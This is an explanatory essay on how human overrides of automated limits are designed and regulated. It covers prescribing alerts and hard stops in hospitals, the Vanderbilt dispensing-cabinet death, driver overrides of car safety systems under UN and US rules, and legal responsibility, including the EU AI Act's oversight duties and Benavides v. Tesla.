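According to AHRQ, the share of prescribing alerts that were clinically relevant ranged from 8 to 83 percent across studies and was mostly between 20 and 40 percent. Suppose doctors override 920 of 1,000 alerts, the same rate as the Medina doctors. The number of relevant alerts they override depends on how many of the 1,000 were relevant and how well the doctors chose which to override.

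| Share of alerts that are relevant | Relevant alerts | Overridden if the doctors choose perfectly | Overridden if they choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 80 | 0 | 74 |
| 20 percent | 200 | 120 | 184 |
| 40 percent | 400 | 320 | 368 |

If 8 percent of alerts are relevant, doctors with perfect judgement would override 92 percent of all alerts. A doctor who accepted every twelfth or thirteenth alert without reading any would have about the same override rate. If 20 percent are relevant, doctors who override 92 percent of alerts must override more than half of the relevant ones, even if every alert they accept is relevant.

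Ignoring alerts has a cost that doctors rarely see. Suppose reading one takes 10 seconds, 8 percent are relevant, and one relevant alert in 100 would prevent serious harm. Preventing one such case then takes

10 / (0.08 · 0.01) = 12,500 seconds

or about three and a half hours of reading. That is cheap for a hospital. But a doctor who gets 20 alerts a day would meet the important one about once in two months, and clicking through all the others would have done no serious harm.

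Blocking the orders instead of questioning them would stop 920 harmless orders to catch 80 relevant ones. By the same break-even reasoning as for lane changes, blocking is better than ignoring every alert only if blocking a harmless order does less than about 9 percent as much harm as letting a relevant one through.

### The trial in Philadelphia

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a stronger block on combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions shown to matter.

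The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened as usual. The other group got what Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

An alert counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent) in the nearly-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (14 percent) in the control group. At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 successes, so the nearly hard stop changed roughly 85 more orders.

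The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the stop would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

The block changed about 21 orders for every patient it delayed. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, but the trial measured prescribing, not bleeding. Letting clinicians override the block did not prevent every delay. Those in the nearly-hard-stop group reordered the drug within 10 minutes after 83 alerts, but four patients who needed treatment still waited. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber, and about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs.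 Some needed them, such as certain patients with HIV.

### Other hard stops, and fewer alerts

In Powers and colleagues' systematic review of hard stops, as summarised by TechTarget, care delivery improved in 11 of 15 studies, but only half of the studies that measured patients' health found a benefit. Clinicians seemed to accept the stops more readily when they rarely encountered them.

A hard stop can also work as an interlock, which lifts once the doctor meets a condition. Some chemotherapy can reactivate hepatitis B. AHRQ's review cites a study in which software blocked chemotherapy orders until the patient had been screened for the virus. Screening rose from 40 to 99 percent, and severe flare-ups of liver disease fell. A blood test was enough to clear this block, whereas the Philadelphia block could keep a patient from getting a drug.

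Evidence that ordinary alerts benefit patients is limited. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. Only about one in seven measured patient outcomes, and most of the 69 failed the review's quality criteria. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) included only randomised trials and prospective comparisons, eight studies with 43,413 patients in total. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but didn't significantly reduce the harm they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95 percent interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, so the result doesn't rule one out.

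Showing fewer alerts may work better. In a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, researchers limited interaction alerts to drug combinations that are dangerous in intensive care. Nurses and doctors gave 12 percent fewer high-risk combinations, and Bell and colleagues report that patients also had shorter stays in intensive care.

Machine learning could do this filtering automatically. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* describes a study at one academic hospital in which such a filter could have cut alerts by 54 percent. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of this kind. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, inappropriate alerts fell in the studies, but none reported testing a model outside the place where it was built. This had changed little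 by July 2026, when *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* described the approach as feasible in single-site studies.

Some of these models predict which alerts the doctor would override and hide them. If doctors override at random, as in the last column of the table, such a filter learns to hide relevant alerts along with the rest. A model that predicts prescribing errors avoids this problem, but somebody has to establish which past orders were errors. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, a 2024 study from Vanderbilt University, used a model to suggest exceptions to existing alert rules, such as leaving hospice patients out of reminders about cholesterol tests. This approach is more cautious because people can read each suggested exception and reject it.

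### The death at Vanderbilt

Seven years earlier, Vanderbilt's hospital in Nashville had a fatal accident involving a simpler override. Its nurses took drugs from computerised cabinets, which normally released only what a pharmacist had approved for that patient. In an emergency, a nurse could override this limit to get many more drugs without that approval.

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, was waiting for a scan and felt claustrophobic. Records give the following times:

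- **2:47 pm:** A doctor's order for the sedative Versed entered the system. A pharmacist approved it two minutes later.
- **2:59 pm:** The nurse RaDonda Vaught typed "VE" and didn't find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.
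- **3:29 pm:** Staff called for emergency help after finding Murphey unresponsive. She died early the next morning.

Vaught continued past several warnings. The screen indicated that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's cap had a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. Vecuronium is also a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* reports that she turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but never read the name on the front. She was also talking to a trainee at the cabinet, and she left Murphey unmonitored after the injection.

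The hospital's own safeguards were weak too. It listed paralysing drugs as high-alert medicines, but PSQH found no specific precautions for removing them by override. The hospital had begun installing bar-code scanners that check a drug against the patient's record, but not yet in the radiology department. By the earlier check, the cabinet gave nurses more authority than their ability justified, since they could get a drug that stops a patient breathing by entering two letters and confirming.

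### How routine the override was

Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt overrode the cabinets every day and couldn't get a bag of fluids without doing so. She said the hospital had told them to because a new records system was causing delays. Her lawyer gave Fortune (2022) a similar account. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a former colleague called by the prosecution agreed that all the hospital's nurses faced delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them.

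The hospital's medication safety officer, however, testified that the delays had ended weeks before the death, according to a University of Florida case summary (2022). Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread. The cabinets recorded each override, so a published count could have shown whether they were. Even if the delays were real, they don't explain this override, since the pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes earlier. Searching by brand name led Vaught to the override, and a habit of overriding probably made it seem routine.

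Prosecutors based their reckless homicide charge partly on the override. In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of that charge but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, as Patient Safety Solutions reports. *Is a Healthcare Infection a Medical Error?* gives her sentence as three years' probation. She had already lost her licence. A state investigator testified that the health department believed the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state did not punish the hospital.

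ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, objected that criminal charges don't prevent mistakes, which are unintentional, and instead lead people to hide them. Hospitals would then lose the reports they need to correct a dispensing cabinet or a dose limit. Vanderbilt itself had already concealed the error by not reporting it, as the law required, to regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip.

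Inspectors then required the hospital to act. Vanderbilt rewrote its rules on monitoring patients after high-alert drugs and made staff complete training on them, according to the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Cabinet makers also changed the search. According to EBSCO, Omnicell offered hospitals a five-letter minimum as an option in 2020, and its competitor BD made five letters standard in 2022. Typing "VERSE" can't bring up vecuronium, and nurses have to type three more letters than before.

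### Which errors deserve a hard limit

Hard limits, which staff can't override, suit errors that no patient's condition could justify and that the software can recognise reliably. They should block an insulin rate 20 times the maximum, but not warfarin with an antibiotic that interacts with it, because some patients need both. If an order lacks only a test result, the software can block it until the result arrives, provided the delay is unlikely to harm the patient. For everything else a soft limit is safer, and designers should expect staff to override most of its alerts.

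Each hard limit also needs a way to release it as quickly as an emergency requires. An antibiotic order can usually wait for a pharmacist to answer the phone, but a patient who can't breathe needs treatment at once. After Murphey's death, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list but left rocuronium, a similar drug, because emergency teams need a paralysing drug immediately to insert a breathing tube. That reason was sound, but the decision left a similar danger in the same cabinets. Keeping rocuronium in a sealed kit that only those teams open would give them the drug just as quickly and keep it out of other nurses' searches.

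Releasing a hard limit on a pump should apply to one infusion only, and a second nurse or a pharmacist should confirm the dose. If a nurse can get past a hard limit only by switching the pump to basic mode, the nurse loses every other limit as well.

Hospitals should revise limits regularly and involve the people who work under them. AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) summarises advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices to involve physicians and pharmacists in choosing hard stops, so that staff have less reason to work round them. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends a standing group that tracks override rates and users' comments and deletes or edits alerts. It also advises showing interaction alerts only for severe risks.

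Such a group can use override counts to decide where to look, but someone then has to read a sample of the cases, as the neonatal researchers did with their 20 blocked doses. New limits also need testing before anyone relies on them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how a neonatal unit programmed pumps with the kinds of mistake found in its own error reports, such as rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, for two imaginary babies weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms. Running the same cases again after each revision would show whether a limit relaxed to reduce alerts still stops a tenfold error.

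## Deciding which input wins in a car

A nurse overrides a soft limit on a pump by reading an alert and confirming the dose. A driver rarely has time for that, so a car has to treat ordinary movements of the wheel and pedals as overrides. A hard push on the accelerator may mean that the driver is trying to escape a danger, or that they meant to press the brake.

Regulators settle part of this. Europe, Japan and dozens of other countries apply UN Regulations, which government delegates negotiate at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva. The United States writes its own standards through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These rules and the industry's own conventions give roughly the following results:

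| What the car is doing | What the driver does | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its lane | Turns the wheel | Driver |
| Holding a speed with cruise control | Presses the accelerator | Whichever asks for more power |
| Holding a speed with cruise control | Presses the brake | Driver |
| Braking in an emergency | Presses the accelerator to the floor | Driver |
| Braking in an emergency | Presses the brake gently | Car, if it is braking harder |
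| Slowing for a speed limit | Presses the accelerator | Driver |
| Driving itself on a motorway | Steers into another vehicle | Car may refuse |
| Standing just in front of an obstacle | Presses the accelerator to the floor | Car |

### Steering against lane keeping

UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, lets a lane-keeping system resist the driver with at most 50 newtons at the rim of the wheel, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of

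50 · 0.19 = 9.5 newton-metres (Nm)

Engineers can let the driver win much sooner. Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, describe a simulated car whose lane centring steered continuously but applied at most 0.5 Nm, which a driver could overcome with a light touch. The system had more authority when there was a stronger reason to intervene. When the car was within a second of leaving its lane, the system could apply up to 3 Nm, or about 16 newtons at the rim.

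UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. The driver must be able to override or switch off such a system safely at any time, and the manufacturer must allow for the driver's reaction time. In a car, the system may hold its lane with a sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s², which may increase by no more than 5 m/s² per second, averaged over half a second.

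Suppose the software misreads the markings on a straight road and steers at both limits. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it would reach the edge of the lane in about one second. Many supervising drivers would react too late. A manufacturer that relies on the driver therefore has to keep the steering well below those limits or make sure the driver is alert. The regulation lists both measures as ways to keep a car controllable.

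Under UN Regulation 157, drivers using automated lane keeping on a motorway may stop watching the road. To override the system by steering, they have to exceed a threshold of force and duration, which varies with how attentive they seem to be. If the driver's input would cause an imminent collision, the car may weaken or ignore it. A car that only assists its driver is not allowed to do this, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

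### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor push on the same steering wheel and each responds to the other's force. The heavier wheel in the Tsukuba experiments was one version. Leaving out friction, the steering equation that Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System*, use becomes

J · θ″ + B · θ′ + K · θ = T_driver + T_motor

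Here θ is the angle of the wheel, J its inertia, B the damping, and K the stiffness with which the wheel returns to the centre. If the driver holds the wheel still, the first two terms disappear:

θ = (T_driver + T_motor) / K

Suppose K is 0.2 Nm per degree and the driver wants the wheel 10 degrees to the right. The driver needs 2 Nm if the motor does nothing, and 5 Nm if it pushes left with 3 Nm. If the motor could push left with 15 Nm, the driver would need up to 17 Nm, far more than Regulation 79 permits. The cap on the motor's torque determines whether the wheel acts as a soft limit or, for most drivers, a hard one.

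Below its cap, the motor often works like a spring that pulls the wheel towards a target angle. With a spring stiffness G, the wheel settles at

θ = (T_driver + G · θ_target) / (K + G)

If G is 0.5 Nm per degree and the target is straight ahead, a push of 3.5 Nm turns the wheel 5 degrees instead of the 17.5 it would otherwise reach. The wheel ends up between the driver's intended angle and the motor's target. That average may be sensible on a bend, but it is a bad one when the driver is trying to pass a stopped car on the right and the software is steering to stay in the lane.

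Yan and colleagues dealt with this by making the motor back off. Their software compares the efforts of the driver and the motor over the last second. If the two are pushing in opposite directions and the difference exceeds a threshold, it multiplies the motor's torque by a gain that falls towards zero:

gain = ½ · g₀ · (1 − tanh[4 · (t − 1)])

where g₀ is the gain when the disagreement began and t is the time since then in seconds. The motor keeps 98 percent of its strength after half a second, 50 percent after one second and 2 percent after a second and a half. Once the gain reaches zero, the software plans a new path in the lane where the car now is. They reason that the driver may understand the situation better than the system does.

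The gradual fade stops the wheel from jerking as the motor releases it. But a car at 100 km/h covers about 40 metres in that second and a half, so a driver in an emergency still has to overpower the motor. The fade only helps with less urgent conflicts over steering, such as a lane change the software failed to predict. In the simulator, the system reduced the risk of drifting out of the lane and supported quick, stable lane changes.

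### Pedals against cruise control

The usual rule for the accelerator is simple:

engine power = the larger of (driver's request, cruise control's request)

A driver using cruise control can press the accelerator to overtake, and the car returns to its set speed afterwards. Pressing the brake normally cancels cruise control until the driver turns it back on. The two pedals differ because a driver who brakes has usually seen something the car hasn't, and wouldn't want it to speed up again by itself.

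Under Regulation 171, when a driver switches off a system that both steers and controls speed, the car must not drop automatically into another mode that keeps it moving, such as plain cruise control. Otherwise the driver could think everything was off while the car was still holding 110 km/h.

### Accelerator against emergency braking

Emergency braking starts when the car detects that it is about to hit something. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the original version of the international rule for cars and vans, requires the system to then brake at 5 m/s² or more. The driver can interrupt the braking by "any positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator all the way down (a kick-down) or operating the indicator. The rule's introduction also mentions steering. India's standard, which ICAT (2026) describes, repeats this.

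The regulation doesn't specify how far a driver must press a pedal or how hard they must steer to override automatic braking. Each manufacturer gives the testing service a list of the driver actions that its cars treat as an override, so the same swerve could cancel the braking in one model and not in another. Engineers can therefore choose actions that suit a particular car, but drivers can't learn a single habit that works in every car.

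Pressing the brake pedal doesn't cancel automatic emergency braking. Under the American standard, NHTSA explains, the system brakes if the driver hasn't and adds force if the driver is braking too gently.

FMVSS 127 requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles at speeds up to 145 km/h. Its track tests don't cover a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator. In the runs without cruise control, the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so a car can still pass even if pressing the accelerator overrides its automatic braking.

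The two sets of rules differ most over the off switch. Regulation 152 permits one, provided that:

- switching off takes at least two deliberate actions;
- the driver can't do it above 10 km/h;
- the system comes back on at the next start.

In some cars, switching off stability control also switches off emergency braking. In January 2026 UN delegates sent forward an amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would require two deliberate actions in that case too.

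NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) prohibits any control whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking, except in some law-enforcement vehicles. Modes such as towing may turn it off as a side effect. Carmakers had argued that drivers need a switch at racetracks and parades, or when a kayak overhangs the windscreen. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system should detect the kayak and turn itself off, and that a car built for public roads has to meet road standards even if somebody races it.

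The 2024 amendments left most of the standard unchanged. A carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 because current systems perform poorly at high speed and in poor light (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). A safety group called this "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

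### Accelerator against speed assistance

Speed assistance uses road signs and maps to work out the speed limit. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the general vehicle safety law, has required it in all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. Manufacturers can choose between a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, and software that reduces engine power. The driver must always be able to exceed the limit by using the accelerator. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start.

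The law lets the driver override the software partly because the software can be wrong about the speed limit. A car that read a 30 km/h sign on a side road and enforced it on a motorway would endanger everyone behind it.

Regulation 171 is stricter while the car itself is holding the chosen speed. If the limit drops below the current setting, the system must slow down automatically, and the manufacturer may not let drivers set a permanent margin above the limit. Drivers can still go faster by pressing the accelerator themselves.

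### When the car refuses the driver

In August 2009 the accelerator of a Lexus stuck under a badly fitting floor mat near San Diego. The car reached more than 100 mph and crashed, killing all four people inside. Brakes are normally stronger than the engine, but at full throttle an ordinary petrol engine stops producing the vacuum that helps the driver press the brake pedal. A driver who pumps the pedal uses up the remaining vacuum, and the brakes may also overheat.

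Toyota recalled millions of vehicles and added brake-throttle priority, which drops the engine towards idle when the driver presses both pedals. Toyota's version acted only if the driver pressed the accelerator first and then braked firmly for more than half a second above 5 mph, so it didn't interfere with hill starts. NHTSA proposed making such software compulsory in 2012 but dropped the plan in 2019, after manufacturers had adopted it voluntarily.

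When a driver gives two contradictory commands, the software follows the one that would do less harm if it were wrong. This rule does not help a driver who presses the wrong pedal, because the car receives only one command. NHTSA concluded in 2011 that many of the reported cases of unintended acceleration were probably pedal errors of this kind.

UN Regulation 175 deals with pedal errors, in which a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake. It came into force on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations lists 59 parties to it. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, the car detects objects in front or behind and prevents the sudden acceleration. Older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal, and Japan will require the device on new automatic cars from September 2028. In the Japanese test, a stationary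 car faces an obstacle 1 or 1.5 metres away with the accelerator fully pressed. The car must avoid the obstacle, or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 percent slower than it otherwise would.

The benefit in that test is modest. A car that accelerates at 4 m/s² for 1.5 metres reaches

√(2 · 4 · 1.5) ≈ 3.5 m/s, or about 12 km/h

Cutting the speed to 8 km/h removes more than half of the impact energy and gives the driver a moment to notice the mistake. Without the device, a driver who kept the pedal down could continue through a shop window.

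Regulation 152 applies to a moving car and treats flooring the accelerator as a sign that the driver is aware of the emergency, so a kick-down cancels the automatic braking. Regulation 175 applies to a car starting off just in front of an obstacle, where drivers almost never want full power, so the car treats the same action as a mistake and ignores it. But a driver who panics at 40 km/h and hits the accelerator instead of the brake falls under Regulation 152, and may cancel the automatic braking.

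Software could use more evidence than the pedal's position. Stamping on the accelerator while steering towards a free lane is probably deliberate, but stamping on it while heading straight for a stopped lorry probably isn't. A driver trapped on a level crossing is a harder case, because driving through the lowered barrier may be the only way out. The car-park device described earlier would need to allow for this, for example by letting the power through if the driver keeps pressing for several seconds.

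### What drivers switch off

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, has checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealers for service. In a study published in 2018, about 93 percent of the cars had front crash prevention switched on, but only about half had their lane systems on. Much of the difference is probably because lane warnings sound far more often than emergency brakes act. In later checks, nearly nine cars in ten had their lane systems on.

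Volkswagen gave NHTSA figures on emergency braking from more than 30,000 European cars that made over 12 million trips. Drivers switched the system off on less than 0.005 percent of trips (about 600), and only 0.2 percent of the cars (about 60) had it switched off more than 10 times. A small group of drivers could therefore account for nearly all of the switching off. Volkswagen argued from these figures that letting drivers switch the system off would reduce safety only slightly.

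NHTSA rejected the argument because American roads and driving habits differ from Europe's. A better objection is that the European switch takes two actions and resets at the next start, so the figures don't show how many drivers would use one that was easy and permanent. But they suggest that an awkward switch does little harm, and the American rule denies that option to drivers with an unusual need.

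In a British trial of speed assistance in the 2000s, drivers spent several months with a limiter that they could override. The limiter reduced speeding, but drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was needed most, and those who meant to speed overrode it most often.

Emergency braking has clear benefits. A partnership of carmakers and NHTSA reported in 2025 that it had cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. For pedestrians and cyclists the reduction was only about 9 percent. An earlier report from the same partnership found that lane systems cut the crashes they target by less than 10 percent. Such a figure mixes two things:

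measured effect = share of cars with the system on · effect when it is on

If half the drivers had switched the system off, a measured effect of 8 percent would mean an effect of 16 percent for those who kept it on.

NHTSA projects that its stricter standard will save at least 360 lives a year, assuming that cars perform on the road as they do on the track.

### A foot resting on the accelerator

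If the driver's input always wins, a foot resting lightly on the accelerator cancels cruise control's gentle braking for traffic. Some cars, including Teslas, display a warning that cruise control won't brake while the pedal is pressed. A pressed accelerator also mattered in the Benavides verdict, which the next section covers.

A foot resting on the accelerator doesn't show that the driver has noticed anything, so it isn't the "positive action" that Regulation 152 requires. A better test is whether the pedal moves after the warning. Pressing it from 10 to 80 percent probably shows an intention, but holding it at 10 percent doesn't prove one. Under this test, though, a driver already accelerating hard past a slower car has to press even harder to keep the car from braking.

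Deciding which input should win is harder when the driver may be asleep. In the system that Saito and colleagues tested, the car slowed to a stop if the driver didn't correct the steering within 10 seconds, but pressing the accelerator cancelled the stop. A sleeping driver's foot could press the accelerator, much as the train driver's legs probably held down the pedal at Waterfall.

### A hand jerking the wheel

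At 100 km/h, jerking the steering wheel 30 degrees accelerates a typical car sideways at about 3 m/s². If the jerk lasts half a second, the car moves 0.4 metres sideways in that time and is then drifting at 1.5 m/s. It crosses the lane marking about 0.8 seconds after the jerk began, unless someone straightens the car.

Under Regulation 171, the driver can override the automated steering at any time, so the car has to let a frightened driver's jerk of the wheel take effect. The designer decides what the car does next. If the jerk switches the automated steering off for good, the driver has to recover alone, but if it only suspends the steering, the system can help bring the car back. The regulation defines an override as a temporary intervention, which fits suspension better.

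Under Regulation 157, the threshold for overriding a car's automation includes a duration, so a short jerk of the steering wheel need not override it. If that duration is 0.3 seconds, a driver who swerves on purpose at 130 km/h travels 11 metres before the car responds. This delay is reasonable when the driver has been reading, but less so when the driver is watching the road, so the threshold has to vary with the driver's attention.

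### False braking with a lorry behind

A car and a lorry are both doing 80 km/h, with the lorry 25 metres behind, when the car brakes for something that isn't there. If the lorry driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes just as hard, the gap shrinks by

speed the car has lost · 1.5 seconds

At 5 m/s², the car can brake for 3.3 seconds before the lorry hits it. But many cars brake at about 9 m/s² in an emergency, and a loaded lorry may manage only 5 m/s². The car's driver then has about 1.4 seconds to realise that the braking is false and press the accelerator. In some situations, Regulation 152 requires a warning 0.8 seconds before the braking. This helps a little, but a driver who hears the warning will first look for the obstacle.

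The accelerator override is therefore a weak defence against false braking when someone is following closely. It is better to prevent the false braking or make it brief. FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking, one in which the car drives over a steel plate and one in which it drives between two parked cars, but these can't show how often a car brakes wrongly on real roads.

Complaints suggest that unwanted automatic braking happens often enough to matter. Automotive Fleet describes an American investigation into "phantom braking" covering about 400,000 Teslas, and complaints about some Hondas and Mazdas. Carmakers argue that the new standard would cause more rear-end collisions. In Geneva in September 2025, France reported a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of complaints to its authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). The carmakers' delegate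 pointed out that drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator, and that the car in Paris had been doing 140 km/h in a city.

Counting false events is difficult because they must be distinguished from justified interventions. Betschinske and Peters (2025) point out in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* that validating emergency braking requires this distinction. Counting the pilots saved by Auto GCAS poses the same difficulty. NHTSA has asked for data on false and unexpected braking along with its proposed delay. In January 2026 the UN working party approved a German and Japanese proposal for a group to revise Regulation 152 (GlobalAutoRegs, *AEBS*, 2026).

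## Deciding who answers for the outcome

A driver can override a car's automatic braking by pressing the accelerator, but if someone dies, a court still has to decide who is responsible. Lawmakers and judges have three main ways to match responsibility to authority. They can hold the person liable and guarantee that the person can override the machine. They can hold the manufacturer responsible for whatever happens while the machine is in control. Or they can divide responsibility after each accident according to what each party contributed.

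### Guaranteeing an override

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Automatic braking and steering made it unclear whether new cars complied. Under an amendment in force since March 2016, an assistance system complies if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

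Because either condition is enough, the treaty doesn't guarantee an override. A car that blocks steering into another vehicle, as UN Regulation 157 allows, still complies, so the person the treaty calls the driver can't always steer.

A further amendment, in force since July 2022, lets an automated driving system satisfy the driver requirement if it complies with a country's technical rules and operating laws. The exception applies only inside that country. Each country decides who answers for a crash when the system is driving.

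Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies the same approach to "high-risk" AI, such as programs that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case;
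- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these duties come close to the earlier rule on ability, authority and responsibility. They don't determine who pays damages or goes to prison when an overseer misses an error, and they don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

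An employer could comply and still leave the earlier hiring manager with responsibility she can't meet. Suppose the program scores 400 video interviews of 20 minutes each, and she has one eight-hour day. She can watch 24 of them, or 6 percent. She may reverse any score, but she has no grounds for reversing the other 94 percent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. They would spread the work over several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might use an override button to correct one faulty report, but the button wouldn't help the developer who watches for the software getting worse over many reports or the compliance officer who orders retraining.

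### Moving liability to the maker

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of liability in automated flight, mainly proposes treating a computer as an extension of the engineers who built it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly require that somebody who designs or uses a system understand what it can do, though that person does not have to be the operator.

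Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, applies this to cars. The government can authorise a self-driving feature if it drives safely and legally without a person monitoring it. While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. An injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The user-in-charge is still responsible for duties such as insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy.

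The immunity depends on who has control, so it ends when the person takes over. If the car asks the person to take over, the immunity also ends when the notice period runs out, even if the person hasn't touched the wheel. Someone who has been reading then answers for a situation they may not yet understand, so the length of the notice matters a great deal. A person who takes the wheel because they suspect a fault also becomes responsible for what follows, which could make a cautious user hesitate.

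A manufacturer can avoid this liability by selling its product as driver assistance, because the Act leaves responsibility with the driver of any car without an authorised feature. Partly for this reason, the Act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could make people think it drives itself. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to put the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody in the driving seat of a private car had the immunity in 2026, and no court had tested it.

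### Dividing fault in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control with steering that kept the car in its lane. It limited its own speed to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

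The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted. McGee would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed, and he knew stopping at signs was his job. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that cruise control wouldn't brake while he held the accelerator. It then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked.

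Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he had overridden the safety features by keeping his foot on the accelerator. It said that no car in the world would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'". It also said that its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no 2019 car could have avoided the crash at that speed.

The victims' side argued that the design had made his carelessness more likely:

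- Tesla let Autopilot run on a road that its own manual excluded, while General Motors already restricted its rival system to suitable roads.
- In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back at once by putting the car in Park and then in Drive.
- The car had detected the obstacles early enough for an alarm to help.

Tesla's point about the accelerator reasonably explains why the car didn't brake, though the two sides disputed whether the pedal had really disabled emergency braking. It is a weak explanation for why the car sounded no alarm, because an alarm takes no authority away from the driver. The argument that the design caused McGee's inattention also has a gap, since one of the victims' experts conceded that she couldn't know whether he would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot.

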